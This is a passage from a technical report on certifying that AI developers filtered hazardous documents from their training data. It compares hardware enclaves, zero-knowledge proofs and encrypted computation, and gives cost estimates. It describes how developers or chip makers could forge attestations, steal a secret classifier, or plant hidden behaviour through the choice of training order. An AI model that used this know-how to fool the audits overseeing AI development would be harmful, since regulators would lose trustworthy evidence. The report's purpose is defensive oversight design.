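The corpus is too large to keep in protected memory, so it stays on disks that the developer controls. The program must therefore copy each document into protected memory once, then hash and score that same copy. If it hashed the whole corpus first and scored it afterwards, it would read each document twice, and the developer could swap the files between the two reads.

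The output needs even more care, because a removal run returns nearly the whole corpus, whereas the Gemini evaluators received a modest set of graded answers. A classifier with 400 million parameters takes up about 800 megabytes, so four terabytes of output could hold 5,000 copies of it. A flaw in the program, or a few lines of dishonest code, could leak the classifier as extra spaces between words. Both sides should therefore inspect the code that writes the output at least as closely as the code that scores documents.

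A smaller output would be safer. The program could release only the root of the filtered corpus and one bit per document, marking it keep or delete. The developer could delete the flagged documents from its own copy. For a billion documents, the list takes up 125 megabytes, less than a sixth of the classifier's size, so a single run could not leak a complete copy of the classifier. As in any removal run, the developer would still learn which documents the classifier flagged.

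### Attesting facts about training data

Other research addresses the developer's half of the problem. In *Attesting Distributional Properties of Training Data for Machine Learning*, Duddu, Das and colleagues (2023) studied how a developer could prove something about a hidden dataset, such as the share of women in it, which they called property attestation. They first tried to infer the share from the finished model, by training a thousand other models on data with known proportions and then training a classifier to distinguish them. This worked well when the dataset was all male or all female. When the required share was about half, the classifier accepted only 13 percent of the models that met the requirement, at a setting meant to limit false acceptances to 5 percent.

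Researchers have also tried cryptography, using two independent servers that compute on data split so that neither can read it. Checking the proportions of different kinds of records in a dataset needed few resources. To prove that a model came from that dataset, however, the servers had to train it again under the same protection. For small networks, this took 18 to 35 minutes and 229 to 1,438 gigabytes of communication. A hazard filter has the same problem, since it is easier to show that a corpus passed a test than that a model was trained on that corpus.

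*LAMINATOR* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024), by members of the same group, moved the idea into an Intel SGX enclave, where a short program reads a dataset, computes the property and hashes the data. The chip then signs the property and the hash together. The property can be anything expressible in Python, such as "fewer than 20,000 documents score above t". Hashing and signing added 0.36 percent to the time needed to prepare and measure a 2-megabyte census dataset, and 2.05 percent for a 100-megabyte set of photographs. Both datasets are far smaller than a training corpus.

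Laminator also includes enclaves for training a model and for measuring its accuracy. Each certificate contains the hashes of the enclave's inputs and outputs, so a checker can link certificates that share a hash. If one certificate attests that a dataset has a certain property and another attests that a model was trained on a dataset with the same hash, the checker can conclude that the model was trained on data with that property.

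*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to large language models, using Intel's TDX with an H100. Training software reads its documents in random order from an outside disk. The program has to hash each document as it reads it, but an ordinary hash of the sequence would change with the order. The system therefore uses a multiset hash, which combines the hashes of individual documents to give the same result in any order, much as a sum does. Common operations took less than 11 percent longer. The framework covers dataset transformations, so a removal run would fit it.

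In both systems, the developer supplies the data and the model, and the program that measures the property is open to inspection. Neither system handles a secret from an outside body, but a hazard filter would add one, the confidential classifier from the double-blind tests.

These systems could also help with the step after filtering, if training ran in enclaves. This is often impractical for large models on processors alone, according to *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026). In the compromise it describes, a small trusted program in the enclave holds the model and the records, an ordinary GPU does the heavy calculation, and the trusted program recomputes a random sample of the GPU's results. With protected GPUs, Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured a slowdown of 10 to 13 percent for training on eight GPUs in one machine.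 They did not test training across many machines, which is how leading developers train. Even a 10 percent slowdown on a run that occupies tens of thousands of GPUs would cost far more than the filter.

Liu and Sharma's training log lets a checker test whether a particular sample was part of the training data, which an institute could use to look for a known dangerous document. But they offer this test only for models whose weights or training data are open, so it would not help with a developer that publishes neither.

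### What a run would cost

Asad and Grunseid ran the same models on the same machine with the protection on and off. With well-configured software, models serving users lost 1 to 3 percent of their speed. With software as shipped, the loss could reach 30 to 40 percent. Calculations on the GPU hardly slowed down. The delay came from communication, including about 12 extra microseconds for each separate instruction the main processor sent to the GPU. In one test, a step of 181 instructions took 2.41 times as long with protection as without it. When they bundled the instructions into one, the step took only 1.04 times as long. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which appears to sell this kind of computing and would benefit from a low figure, but they do report the bad configurations alongside the good ones. Trask and colleagues also cite an overhead below 5 percent, though they took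 that figure from NVIDIA rather than measuring it.

These tests timed models that generate text one token at a time. A classifier reads a document in one pass and can process many documents together, which should put its overhead near the low end of the range. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports that on an H200 GPU the overhead shrank as batches and inputs grew. A small classifier also fits on one GPU, which avoids the overhead of encrypting traffic between GPUs.

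Suppose the classifier has 400 million parameters and needs about two arithmetic operations per parameter to read one token. The example corpus of a billion documents contains a trillion tokens, so scoring it takes about 8 × 10²⁰ operations. An H100 can in principle do nearly 10¹⁵ operations a second. If it runs at a third of that speed, the work takes 2.4 million seconds, or about 670 hours on one GPU.

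| Part of the run | Basis | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring a trillion tokens | Assumed classifier of 400 million parameters | 670 GPU-hours |
| Enclave overhead, good configuration | 1 to 3 percent | 7 to 20 GPU-hours |
| Enclave overhead, software as shipped | 30 to 40 percent | 200 GPU-hours or more |
| Sending the text to the GPUs in large batches (part of the overhead) | About 10 gigabytes a second per GPU | 7 GPU-minutes |
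| Hashing the corpus | Speeds in Laminator's tests | 2 to 12 processor-hours |

A hundred GPUs would finish in about seven hours, which would cost around $2,000 at an assumed three dollars per GPU-hour. The true figure could easily be a few times higher or lower without changing the conclusion. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on the same corpus takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so this filter would add a little over a tenth of a percent to the computation.

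Careless programming could add more to the cost than the enclave itself. If the program sent documents to the GPU one at a time, with 181 instructions for each, the extra 12 microseconds per instruction would add up to about 600 GPU-hours and nearly double the cost. Sending documents in batches of 64 would reduce the extra time to less than 10 GPU-hours.

The cost depends most on the size of the classifier. A general-purpose language model with 70 billion parameters, reading each document with written instructions, would need 175 times as much computation. That is about 117,000 GPU-hours, nearly a quarter of the computation for the training run in this example, and would cost about $350,000. Using a term list to select documents for the classifier would cut the cost, as it did for O'Brien and colleagues. The machine's owner could then estimate from the volume of encrypted traffic how many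 documents the list had selected, unless the program sent dummy documents to hide the number.

The classifier can run without protected GPUs. Chrapek, Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues (2024), in *Fortify Your Foundations*, ran language models with 7 and 13 billion parameters entirely on Intel CPUs, and using enclaves slowed the models by less than 10 percent. CPUs are much slower than GPUs, but they may be fast enough for a small classifier or a smaller dataset.

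The larger expense is probably staff time. Trask and colleagues report that the main obstacles in the Gemini tests were legal agreements and code review, not computing. An institute could spread that cost by reviewing one filter program and using it with every developer.

### What an accepted attestation leaves open

A standard program used by many developers will need updates, and each update changes the measurement. For convenience, an institute could keep a list of approved versions and accept any of them. *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox* (Husain and Nguyen, 2026) shows what could go wrong, using Apple's Private Cloud Compute as its example. This service processes data from Apple devices on protected servers. Before sending anything, a device checks that the server's software appears in a public log of approved releases. Apple also uses the service to turn raw camera data into photographs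 with signed proof of their origin, so the server has to handle the raw image unencrypted.

Husain and Nguyen built a small imitation of this system on their own computers, with two server programs that each received a photograph, resized it and sent it back. The second program also used the photograph for one step of training a tiny neural network and stored part of the gradient, the set of numbers used to adjust the network. For a network this simple, dividing one part of the gradient by another recovers the input exactly.

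Both programs were on the approved list. Over 27 photographs, both passed every check and returned byte-for-byte identical files. The second program kept roughly 48 kilobytes for each photograph, and from these the researchers could reconstruct a reduced version of 64 by 64 pixels almost perfectly. The extra work delayed the reply by at most about 2 milliseconds. The researchers acknowledge that the experiment does not show that Apple does anything like this.

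The two programs had different measurements, so the user's device could tell them apart. But the device was set to accept any program on the list, and a measurement does not show what a program does with the data. Similarly, an approved hazard-filter program could return the right count while storing a copy of the classifier. The output would not reveal the theft, and the certificate would be valid.

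The enclave worked as designed in this scenario, so better hardware would not fix the problem. The institute should name one measurement for each run and accept no other, and it should add a version to its list only after someone it trusts has read the code. It could also adopt a safeguard from Laminator, whose checker holds a table linking each approved measurement to the exact claims that program may make. A program approved for counting flagged documents then could not certify a removal run.

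Husain and Nguyen also recommend giving the program only temporary memory, and turning off permanent storage and outgoing communication unless an independent reviewer has approved them. Reproducible builds matter too, because reviewing the source code helps little if nobody can show that the running software was built from it. They cite a reverse-engineering study that found outsiders could not establish that Apple's running software was built from its published code.

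Code review does less to protect the corpus, because the developer can read the program's code but not the weights, which determine what the program flags. Husain and Nguyen point out that a neural network's weights can produce complicated, data-dependent behaviour that isn't visible in the code.

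## Who must be trusted when the proof rests on a chip

Every check described so far ends with a signature from a chip. An institute that has read the code, rebuilt it and compared the measurements must still trust the chip to sign only true reports and its maker to certify only genuine chips. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two guarantees that such hardware can offer. These are integrity, which means that the agreed program really produced the output, and confidentiality, which means that nobody saw what the program was meant to hide. For a hazard filter, the certificate is false if integrity fails, and the classifier or the corpus leaks if confidentiality fails.

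### The parties behind one signature

An attested run depends on at least four parties, though one company may fill several of the roles.

| Party | What it could do alone | What it could do with the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Sign reports about enclaves that never existed, or ship weakened firmware | Certify a run that never happened and hand over the classifier |
| Owner of the machine | Stop, delay or restart a run | Give the developer physical access |
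| Verification service | Approve a false report or reject a true one | Lead the institute to send the classifier to an unprotected computer |
| Author of the enclave software | Insert a flaw that miscounts or leaks | Hide the classifier in the output that the developer receives |

The chip maker has the most power because it holds the master key that marks chips as genuine. With the master key, it could certify a key that isn't in any chip and use that key to sign anything. The institute would see a valid report, encrypt the classifier for an enclave that doesn't exist, and send it to whoever held that key.

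The institute can reduce its dependence on the three parties other than the chip maker. It can check the chip's signature itself, read and rebuild the software, and insist on a different machine. It cannot make its own server chips, so it can only choose among the few companies that sell them. In the 2026 test of Gemini, Google held, at least in part, every role except the chip maker's.

### Why a hazard filter is a hard case

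An enclave usually guards against a cloud provider that has thousands of customers, little interest in any one customer's data, and a business to lose if it is caught spying. Customers who are still worried can switch providers.

A developer that runs the institute's classifier in its own data center owns both the building and the machine. It benefits from a false certificate, and it is the party from which the institute most wants to hide the criteria. It may employ hardware engineers and have months to work unobserved. It also chooses the documents that enter the enclave, an advantage an ordinary thief would not have.

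Renting from a cloud company only partly separates these roles. Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, so a cloud provider may profit when the developer passes the check.

### What physical access can defeat

According to Shavit (2023), hardware security specialists generally accept that someone with unlimited physical access to a chip can undermine its attestation. In 2025, academic researchers demonstrated this on servers sold for confidential computing. Two attacks worked only on machines with an older type of memory, but a third, TEE.fail, worked on current ones. SecurityWeek reported that TEE.fail defeats Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP. It also breaks the attestation of Nvidia's protected GPUs, which depends on an enclave in the main processor. The Gemini test used TDX with an Nvidia GPU.

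SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports a further attack, from September 2026, by researchers from three universities and Google. It requires control of a server's software, brief physical access and cheap equipment. On Intel's TDX, the researchers took full control of protected virtual machines and forged attestations, so both secrecy and attestation failed. The effect on AMD's SEV-SNP was more limited. No simple software patch can fix the weakness.

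Intel and AMD replied that physical attacks fall outside their threat models, the lists of attackers their products are designed to resist. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no plans for a fix, and Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's earlier position. AMD has made an exception at least once, as its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists firmware updates, from December 2025, against another physical attack it considered out of scope.

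Intel (2026) describes in a technical paper what its memory protection covers. The stronger mode adds a cryptographic check that memory has not changed.

| What the attacker attempts | Through software | Physically, standard mode | Physically, stronger mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read protected memory | Protected | Partly protected | Partly protected |
| Alter protected memory | Protected | Not protected | Partly protected |
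| Put back old contents | Protected | Not protected | Not protected |

In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), the security writer Bruce Schneier objected that physical access is exactly the threat enclaves exist to stop. The vendors' position is defensible for a customer of a large, well-guarded cloud, where few people can touch the machines. But Schneier's objection seems decisive for a hazard filter run in the developer's own building, at least when the criteria are sensitive.

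Attestation also does not show where the machine is. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on the protocol that combines attestation with an encrypted connection. An attacker could redirect a connection from a legitimate server to a compromised machine without the client noticing. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. An institute could therefore check an uncompromised machine but send its classifier to a compromised one in another country. Encrypting the classifier with a key from the signed report helps only if the report comes from an intact chip.

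Intel advises anyone relying on attestation to understand how the machine is physically protected, and notes that owners can use their certificates to show which machines they control. An institute could follow this advice by accepting attestations only from a list of approved machines in buildings it has inspected.

### Where to put the machine

Whoever hosts the machine has the best chance of attacking it, so the secret of the party that does not host is more exposed.

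| Location | More exposed secret | Who could most easily fake the result | What has to travel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's site | Classifier | Developer | Classifier only |
| Third-party cloud | Either, depending on the provider's ties | Cloud provider | Classifier, and the corpus unless the developer already stores it there |
| Neutral facility | Neither, if the custodians are honest | Custodians | Classifier and corpus |
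| Institute's site | Corpus | Institute | Corpus only |

Moving the four terabytes of text in the example corpus takes under an hour on a 10-gigabit line and costs $200 at an assumed price of five cents a gigabyte. A petabyte of images and video would take nine days and cost $50,000. The program sends back very little data if it returns only a hash and a keep-or-delete bit for each document.

The larger obstacle is legal, because licences or data-protection law may forbid the developer to take some of the text off its premises, and its lawyers would have to review the rest. Each extra copy could also be stolen or demanded in copyright litigation. If the institute's criteria are not very sensitive and the developer's corpus contains user data, they could reasonably use the developer's site. That site is hard to justify if the criteria draw on classified weapons research, because a false certificate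 can be corrected but a leak cannot be undone.

### Shavit's trusted cluster

Shavit describes a neutral facility, the trusted cluster, made up of chips that both sides trust. It has no connection to the outside world and no permanent storage. A third party would run it, or the two sides would oversee it together. The developer first reports only hashes of its files. Later it brings the files to the cluster, which checks them against the hashes, runs the agreed tests and outputs "passed" or "failed".

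Shavit designed the cluster to repeat parts of a training run and check whether the developer had described it truthfully. He warns that such clusters could be difficult to maintain and suggests building one for each type of chip. Running a hazard filter is much less demanding. At the 670 GPU-hours estimated earlier, one server with eight GPUs could score the whole corpus in three and a half days, so the cluster could be a single machine in a locked room with guards from both sides.

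Shavit's cluster mainly protects the developer's files. With a hazard filter, the institute's criteria are secret too, so the developer's staff must not be alone with the machine either. Shavit cites the US Census Bureau's secured centers, where researchers work with sensitive data, as a precedent.

A neutral room could still use enclaves. An attacker would then have to get past both the guards and the chip, and outsiders would have a signature to check. But outsiders would have to trust the custodians, because a custodian with time alone at the machine could forge the signature.

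Shavit also proposes inspecting chips afterwards, at the developer's site or a neutral site. He argues that most hardware attacks damage a chip in ways that are nearly impossible to hide, especially in tamper-evident packaging. The later results weaken this argument because some attacks need only brief access and may leave little for an inspector to find. Even if an inspection detected tampering, it would come too late to protect a classifier that had already been stolen.

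### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes hardware that would resist tampering by its owner. The design seals an AI chip, its memory and a second processor, called the guarantee processor, inside one tamper-proof enclosure. The guarantee processor sits between the AI chip and everything outside. It can inspect what goes in and out, encrypt it and sign statements about the work. If someone tampers with the enclosure, the device erases its secrets, including the signing key, and could also destroy the chip.

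The whole design would be open source, so that rivals could examine it. The guarantee processor could just verify claims, or it could also enforce rules, such as blocking the training of any model above a certain size that lacks particular safety features. Anyone from the chip's owner to a group of states could hold the power to set those rules. To keep the rules and security fixes current, the processor could block the chip unless the owner installed an update every few months.

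A hazard filter would need only the verifying part. The guarantee processor could sign the certificate, and the same type of device could later sign a statement about the data used in training, which would help show that the finished model was trained on the filtered corpus. Petrie and colleagues do not discuss hazard filters, but the possible uses they list include tests that keep the developer's model secret from the evaluator and the evaluator's questions secret from the developer.

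Nobody can buy such a device yet. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but expect that strong physical security and good verification protocols could take several years to develop. Early versions might rely on existing confidential computing, a modified network card, locks, seals and security cameras. This setup would be similar to Shavit's guarded room, but with sensors instead of guards.

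### When the parties answer to different governments

Intel, AMD and Nvidia are all American companies. When a European institute uses their chips to check an American developer, the chip maker and the developer answer to the same government. If that government persuaded or compelled the chip maker to sign a false report, the institute's classifier could be exposed without anyone touching a server. A Chinese developer checked by an American institute on American chips would have the same worry about its corpus.

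SC Media notes that supporters promote confidential computing as a key technology for Europe's "sovereign cloud" plans. Even with a repaired connection protocol, European users would still depend on foreign chip makers. Outsiders would also struggle to examine some of the hardware. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) describes a proprietary system with few detailed specifications.

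Because a chip maker and a developer could collude to build a back door into the firmware, Shavit recommends open-source designs for the part of the chip that protects its keys and checks its firmware. Google's OpenTitan project has produced one, and several large chip designers have agreed to adopt another, called Caliptra. An open design does not prove that a particular chip follows it, so Petrie and colleagues suggest taking some components apart to compare them with the plans, and monitoring the factories that make them.

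Sampling works less well for a filter than for the large training runs that both proposals address. A developer needs thousands of altered chips to hide such a run, and inspectors have to find only one. But the developer needs only one altered server to steal a classifier. In response, the institute could choose the machine itself, at random and at the last moment, from a large stock that neither side has prepared for the run.

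### Two vendors, or a later re-run

An institute worried about relying on one chip maker could run the filter on both Intel's and AMD's hardware and accept the result only if the two certificates agree. If an attacker has an independent 5 percent chance of defeating each machine, the chance of defeating both, and so faking the result, falls to 0.25 percent. But the secret classifier now sits on two machines, so the chance that at least one leaks it rises to 9.75 percent.

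The chances are not really independent either, because the recent physical attacks affected both vendors and a developer hosting both machines would have access to both. If both machines used Nvidia GPUs, they would also share a supplier. The machines would also have to use the agreed number format, or their results could differ even without cheating.

The other option is to keep the files and repeat the run later, on different hardware in a neutral place. Each side stores its own file and salt, so neither secret reaches anyone new. The published commitments prevent the developer from bringing a cleaner corpus and the institute from bringing a different classifier. If the developer says it has lost its copy, the institute could treat that as a failure, much as Shavit counts a refusal to cooperate as a sign of guilt.

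A re-run on a small random sample can catch a developer that fakes a removal run and keeps the whole example corpus, including the 1,094,900 documents that the classifier would have flagged. If the institute scores 10,000 random documents from the supposedly filtered corpus, which takes about 24 seconds on one GPU, it should find about 11 above the threshold. The chance of finding none is less than 1 in 50,000. A developer that kept only a thousand flagged documents of its choice would almost certainly escape the sample, and catching it would take a full re-run.

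A full re-run would expose a fake certificate even if the developer had defeated the hardware's protections, but it would not reveal that someone had stolen the classifier, because the certificate would still be correct and match the re-run.

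## Zero-knowledge proofs and computing on encrypted data

An institute that does not want to rely on a chip maker can use cryptography instead. In a zero-knowledge proof, one party, the prover, shows that it did a calculation correctly on hidden inputs, and anyone can check the proof without learning more than the result. Two related techniques, two-party computation and homomorphic encryption, let people calculate with data they cannot read. These methods do not depend on guarding a machine or on who owns the building it is in. But they are so slow that they can cover only a sample of a large corpus, and a zero-knowledge proof cannot by itself keep both the data and the criteria secret.

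### How to prove one score

Proof systems work with whole numbers, so the prover first rounds the classifier's weights. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for proving facts about a hidden language model. The system multiplies each number by a public scale, drops the fractional part, and does all the arithmetic modulo a 255-bit prime.

The prover then writes the whole calculation as a list of constraints, equations that hold only if each step is right. A constraint checks an answer without computing it. For division with rounding, *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) uses the equation 2a + c = 2cb + r, where b is the claimed result of dividing a by c, and r must lie between 0 and 2c − 1. For example, 17 divided by 5 is 3.4, which rounds to 3, and the equation becomes 39 = 30 + 9. A prover who claimed 4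 would need r to be −1, and one who claimed 2 would need r to be 19, both outside the allowed range of 0 to 9.

Text classifiers also use functions, such as exponentials, that simple equations cannot express. For these, the prover shows that each pair of input and output appears in a public table. The checker computes the table itself, since a dishonest prover could otherwise fill it with the values of a different function. Finally, to prove that the score f(d) is below the threshold t, the prover shows that t − f(d) − 1 lies between zero and a fixed limit, which would be false if the score had reached the threshold.

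A classifier with 400 million parameters does about 200 billion multiplications to read 512 tokens. The checker cannot go through every multiplication, and the numbers are secret. So the prover commits to its weights and intermediate values, and the checker uses a technique called sumcheck to test them at random points.

Suppose the prover has committed to a table of four numbers, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and claims that they add up to 10. The formula T(x, y) = 1 + 2x + y gives the four entries when x and y are each 0 or 1, and it also has a value for any other x and y. The prover adds T(x, 0) and T(x, 1) and sends the result, 3 + 4x. The checker confirms that its values at x = 0 and x = 1, which are 3 and 7, add up to 10. It then picks a random x, say 5, for which the formula gives 23. The prover must now show that T(5, 0) and T(5, 1) add up to 23, so it sends T(5, y), which is 11 + y, and the checker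 confirms that 11 + 12 = 23. The checker picks a random y, say 8, and gets 19. The prover then opens its commitment at the single point (5, 8), and the checker confirms that T is 19 there.

A prover who claimed a total of 11 would have to send a false formula in the first round, such as 3 + 5x, which agrees with the true formula only at x = 0. The checker picks x from about 2²⁵⁵ numbers, so it will practically never pick 0. The false claim then carries through the remaining rounds to the opening, where it fails. Each round halves the table, so the longest such check that Liang and colleagues run, on a table of eight million entries, takes only 23 rounds.

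The prover adds random masks to the messages and commitments so that they reveal nothing about the table. It can also replace the checker's random picks with hashes of its own commitments, which turns the conversation into a single file that anyone can check later. Cryptographers call such a file a zk-SNARK, for "zero-knowledge succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge". The final "knowledge" means that the prover must actually have the files behind the commitments, as a certificate requires. Allen and colleagues warn that people in the cryptocurrency business often use "ZK" for any short proof, including proofs that hide nothing, so a developer should check that the product it uses conceals its inputs.

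Some of these systems need a public string of numbers generated from a secret, and anyone who kept the secret could forge proofs. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues use a string that more than 75 participants generated together, which is safe if at least one of them was honest. Another version needs no such string but produces longer proofs. Both versions depend far less on any single party than a chip does, because one company holds the chip's master key.

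### ZkAudit

ZkAudit, built by Waiwitlikhit and colleagues, comes closest to proving that a hazard filter ran. In the first of its two stages, the developer proves how it trained the model. It commits to every training example, sorts the commitments, and uses random bits from a public source to fix the order of training, so that it cannot choose an order that plants hidden behavior in the model. The developer then trains the model and proves each step, including how it calculated the model's errors and updated its weights. It publishes these proofs with a commitment to the final weights.

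In the second stage, an outsider sends the developer an audit function F, which can be any calculation on the training data and the weights. The developer runs F on the committed files and publishes the answer with a proof. Both stages use the same commitments, so the developer cannot train on one dataset and run the audit on another.

Waiwitlikhit and colleagues tested this on image classifiers and a film recommender. Proving one training step on one image took between 47.5 and 328 seconds, depending on the numerical precision. The proof was 9 kilobytes and took about 10 milliseconds to check. Training with rounded numbers reduced accuracy by at most 0.7 percentage points on three image datasets.

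They then ran several audits, including one for an imaginary copyright holder checking whether a picture is in the training data. A neural network turns each training image into a list of numbers describing its features, and the developer proves that none of these lists is close to the list for the protected picture. For a dataset of 1,020 flower photographs, the audit cost $108 in rented computing, or about 10 cents an image. A hazard filter could be audited the same way. A secret function would score each document, and the developer would prove that no score reached the threshold.

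ZkAudit also proves that the model was trained on the certified corpus, which a filter certificate alone does not. However, proving the training of a large model this way is infeasible. Even if a document took no longer to prove than a small image, at 47.5 seconds each, a billion documents would take 1,500 machine-years. The image models had about 3.5 million parameters, while a leading language model has at least tens of thousands of times as many. ZkAudit also reveals the model's architecture and cannot detect deliberately poisoned data. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues add that an auditor needs separate evidence that the data is genuine and that the developer processed it correctly before the proof began.

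Liang and colleagues' protocol proves a finished model's test score rather than how the model was trained. The auditor says what it wants to measure, the developer commits to the model, and only then does the auditor choose the test text, so the developer cannot adjust the model to the test. The developer then proves the model's score on that text. An institute could use this to check that a secret model does badly on hazardous questions. However, the developer would see the questions, and a test of a finished model would not show whether a filter ran.

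### One prover and two secrets

In ZkAudit, the outsider gives F to the developer. This doesn't hurt a copyright holder, since the developer may well have the picture already. With a hazard filter, F is the institute's classifier, so sharing it would reveal the criteria that are meant to stay secret.

The prover has to supply every intermediate value of the calculation, which it cannot compute without both the classifier's weights and the text. A developer proving the result alone would therefore need the classifier and learn the criteria, while an institute proving it alone would need the corpus. Committing to the classifier does not help, because the commitment hides it from the people who check the proof but the prover still needs it. The protocol of Liang and colleagues does not face this problem because its one secret is the model, which the prover owns.

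An enclave could hold both files and produce the proof. The chip would then be needed only to keep the files secret. Someone who broke the enclave could still steal the classifier but could not forge a result, because the proof would fail. However, at the speed that Liang and colleagues report, proving a calculation takes about 3,000 times as long as doing it, assuming the same GPU does the plain calculation at a third of its maximum speed.

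Without an enclave, the two sides have to calculate together on data that neither can read in full.

### Two-party computation

In a two-party computation, each side splits its secret numbers into random pieces and gives one piece of each to the other side. Suppose all arithmetic wraps around at 100. To share the number 7, the developer picks a random number, say 63, keeps it, and sends the institute 44. The two pieces add up to 107, which wraps around to 7, but neither piece alone reveals anything about the secret. The institute shares a weight of 3 in the same way, keeping 23 and sending 80. To add the two secrets, each side adds up its own pieces. The developer gets 143, which wraps around to 43, and the institute gets 67. These add up to 110, which wraps around to 10, the correct sum.

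The two sides can add shared numbers without communicating, but they must exchange messages to multiply them, and comparisons and exponentials take many more messages. Running a classifier this way requires messages at every layer for every document. At the end, each side holds one piece of the answer, and anyone who receives both pieces can read it. The two sides can agree to send the pieces to the institute, the developer, or both. If the program adds up the flags before anyone sees them, only the total is revealed.

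Nothing described so far prevents a false answer, because the developer could change one of its pieces and turn a flag into a pass. Most published protocols ignore this problem. According to the survey *Private Transformer Inference in MLaaS* (2025), they usually assume that every party is "honest-but-curious", meaning it follows the rules but tries to learn what it can from the messages it receives. That assumption does not fit a developer with a motive to fake the result.

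Protocols that resist cheating attach a tag to each piece, computed with a key that neither side knows in full. A party that alters a piece cannot produce the matching tag, so the other side notices and stops. The joint calculation must also compute the hash tree of the corpus and compare it with the published commitment, or the developer could supply different documents. Ordinary hash functions are slow to compute this way, so the developer would need one designed for this kind of arithmetic, such as Poseidon, which Waiwitlikhit and colleagues mention for their proofs. As with an enclave, the institute would have to count an abandoned run as a failure.

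Protecting against cheating adds a lot of communication. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues roughly estimate that training a small eight-layer image network this way could take up to 5 petabytes of communication, costing $450,000 in network fees. Running a classifier takes far less communication than training one, and newer protocols are faster. In *Mosformer*, Cheng, Xia and colleagues (2025) report a cheat-resistant protocol up to 5.3 times faster than earlier ones on a basic building block of models like BERT and GPT-2. On the full models, its speed during the run was similar to that of systems that assume honesty. However, it needs three parties, and three-party protocols usually depend on no two of them colluding, so the institute and the developer would have to find a third party that neither could persuade to collude. In *SMASH*, Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report a speedup of up to 18.9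 times over other cheat-resistant systems, with up to 103 times less communication.

A joint calculation also convinces only the people who took part in it. The developer and the institute could convince outsiders by generating a zero-knowledge proof inside the joint calculation, but the overheads of the two methods would multiply.

### Sending the classifier under encryption

Homomorphic encryption needs much less communication. The institute encrypts the classifier's weights and sends them to the developer, which applies them to its documents without being able to read the weights.

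Suppose the institute's secret key is 1,009 and two of its weights are 3 and 4. It hides each weight by adding a multiple of the key, which turns 3 into 5,048 and 4 into 2,022. The developer has a document with the values 7 and 5. It multiplies 5,048 by 7 and 2,022 by 5, adds the results, and sends back 45,446. The institute divides this by 1,009 and keeps the remainder, 41, which is 3 × 7 + 4 × 5. The institute gets this result without seeing the document or showing the developer its weights. This toy scheme would be easy to break because anyone who guessed a couple of weights could work out the key. Real schemes add random noise, which grows with each multiplication, and much of the computing goes into limiting it.

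The documents never leave the developer's computers, and only the institute can decrypt. It should not decrypt a score for every document, since it could learn a lot about the corpus from the scores. The developer can compare the scores with the encrypted threshold and add up the flags while they are still encrypted, so that the institute decrypts only the count. Comparisons take a lot of computation under this kind of encryption, as do the nonlinear steps inside the classifier. *HE-OFT* (2026), which covers a related problem in training, notes that the nonlinear steps in the attention layers account for most of the computation when running a transformer under encryption.

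Both sides can abuse this arrangement. The developer can multiply any encrypted number by zero and return the result, which the institute would decrypt as a count of zero flagged documents. The developer can also return something other than a count. Even if the institute announces only "pass" or "fail", the developer could send an encrypted comparison of the threshold with a number of its choice and learn from the reply which is larger. About 16 replies would reveal a threshold stored with 16 bits. In a removal run, the institute would have to answer for each of a billion documents, which could reveal nearly a sixth of the classifier to the developer. The institute could announce a false count, and nobody else could check it.

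The roles can also be reversed, so that the developer encrypts its documents, the institute applies the classifier to them, and the developer decrypts the scores. Most systems for private use of AI models work this way, because they protect a customer's question from the company that runs the model. For a hazard filter, the developer would have to send the institute an encrypted copy of the corpus, which would be much larger than the original. The developer would also see the score of every document, and with enough scores it could train a good imitation of the classifier.

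HE-OFT describes a third option, a system called slytHErin, which keeps the model encrypted under a key shared among several parties so that no single party can decrypt it. The system converts each encrypted prediction so that only the party that requested it can read it.

### Proofs on both sides

The developer can close its own loophole with a zero-knowledge proof that it applied the agreed operations to the institute's encrypted weights and to the documents under its published root. It does not need to know the weights, because the proof covers a calculation on their encrypted values, which it has. This avoids the obstacle that prevents either side from proving the result alone.

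In the full protocol, the institute would publish a hash of the encrypted classifier as its commitment and prove that the hashed file is a valid encryption of a classifier. The developer would compute the encrypted count, add fresh noise so that it reveals nothing about individual documents, and send it with a proof of the computation. The institute would check this proof before decrypting, so that it never decrypts a classifier weight disguised as the count. It would then publish the count with a proof that it decrypted correctly. Outsiders could check every proof without trusting either party.

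In theory, this design does everything the certificate requires, but researchers are still developing the building blocks. *Maverick* (2026), a system for private and verifiable use of language models, cites recent work, including a 2026 paper by Thibault, Walter and Zhang on proofs for multiplying encrypted matrices. A classifier contains many such multiplications, along with nonlinear steps that are harder to encrypt and prove.

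Keeping most of the classifier public would reduce the computation needed. The developer would run an open text model over its documents to get a list of features for each one. Only a small final layer, which turns the features into a score, would be the institute's secret and need encryption. HE-OFT reports that CryptPEFT, a two-party system of roughly this kind, takes 2.26 seconds for one image. At that speed, a billion documents would take 72 machine-years. The developer would still have to prove that the features came from its committed documents, but it could do this without the institute because the text model is public. This classifier might be less accurate than one the institute had trained in full, and the developer would know which features it uses.

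### What a whole corpus would cost

Proving the score of every document in the example corpus would cost $100 million at ZkAudit's price of 10 cents an item. The actual cost could be higher, because the example classifier has over a hundred times as many parameters as ZkAudit's image models, or lower, because proof software has improved since 2024.

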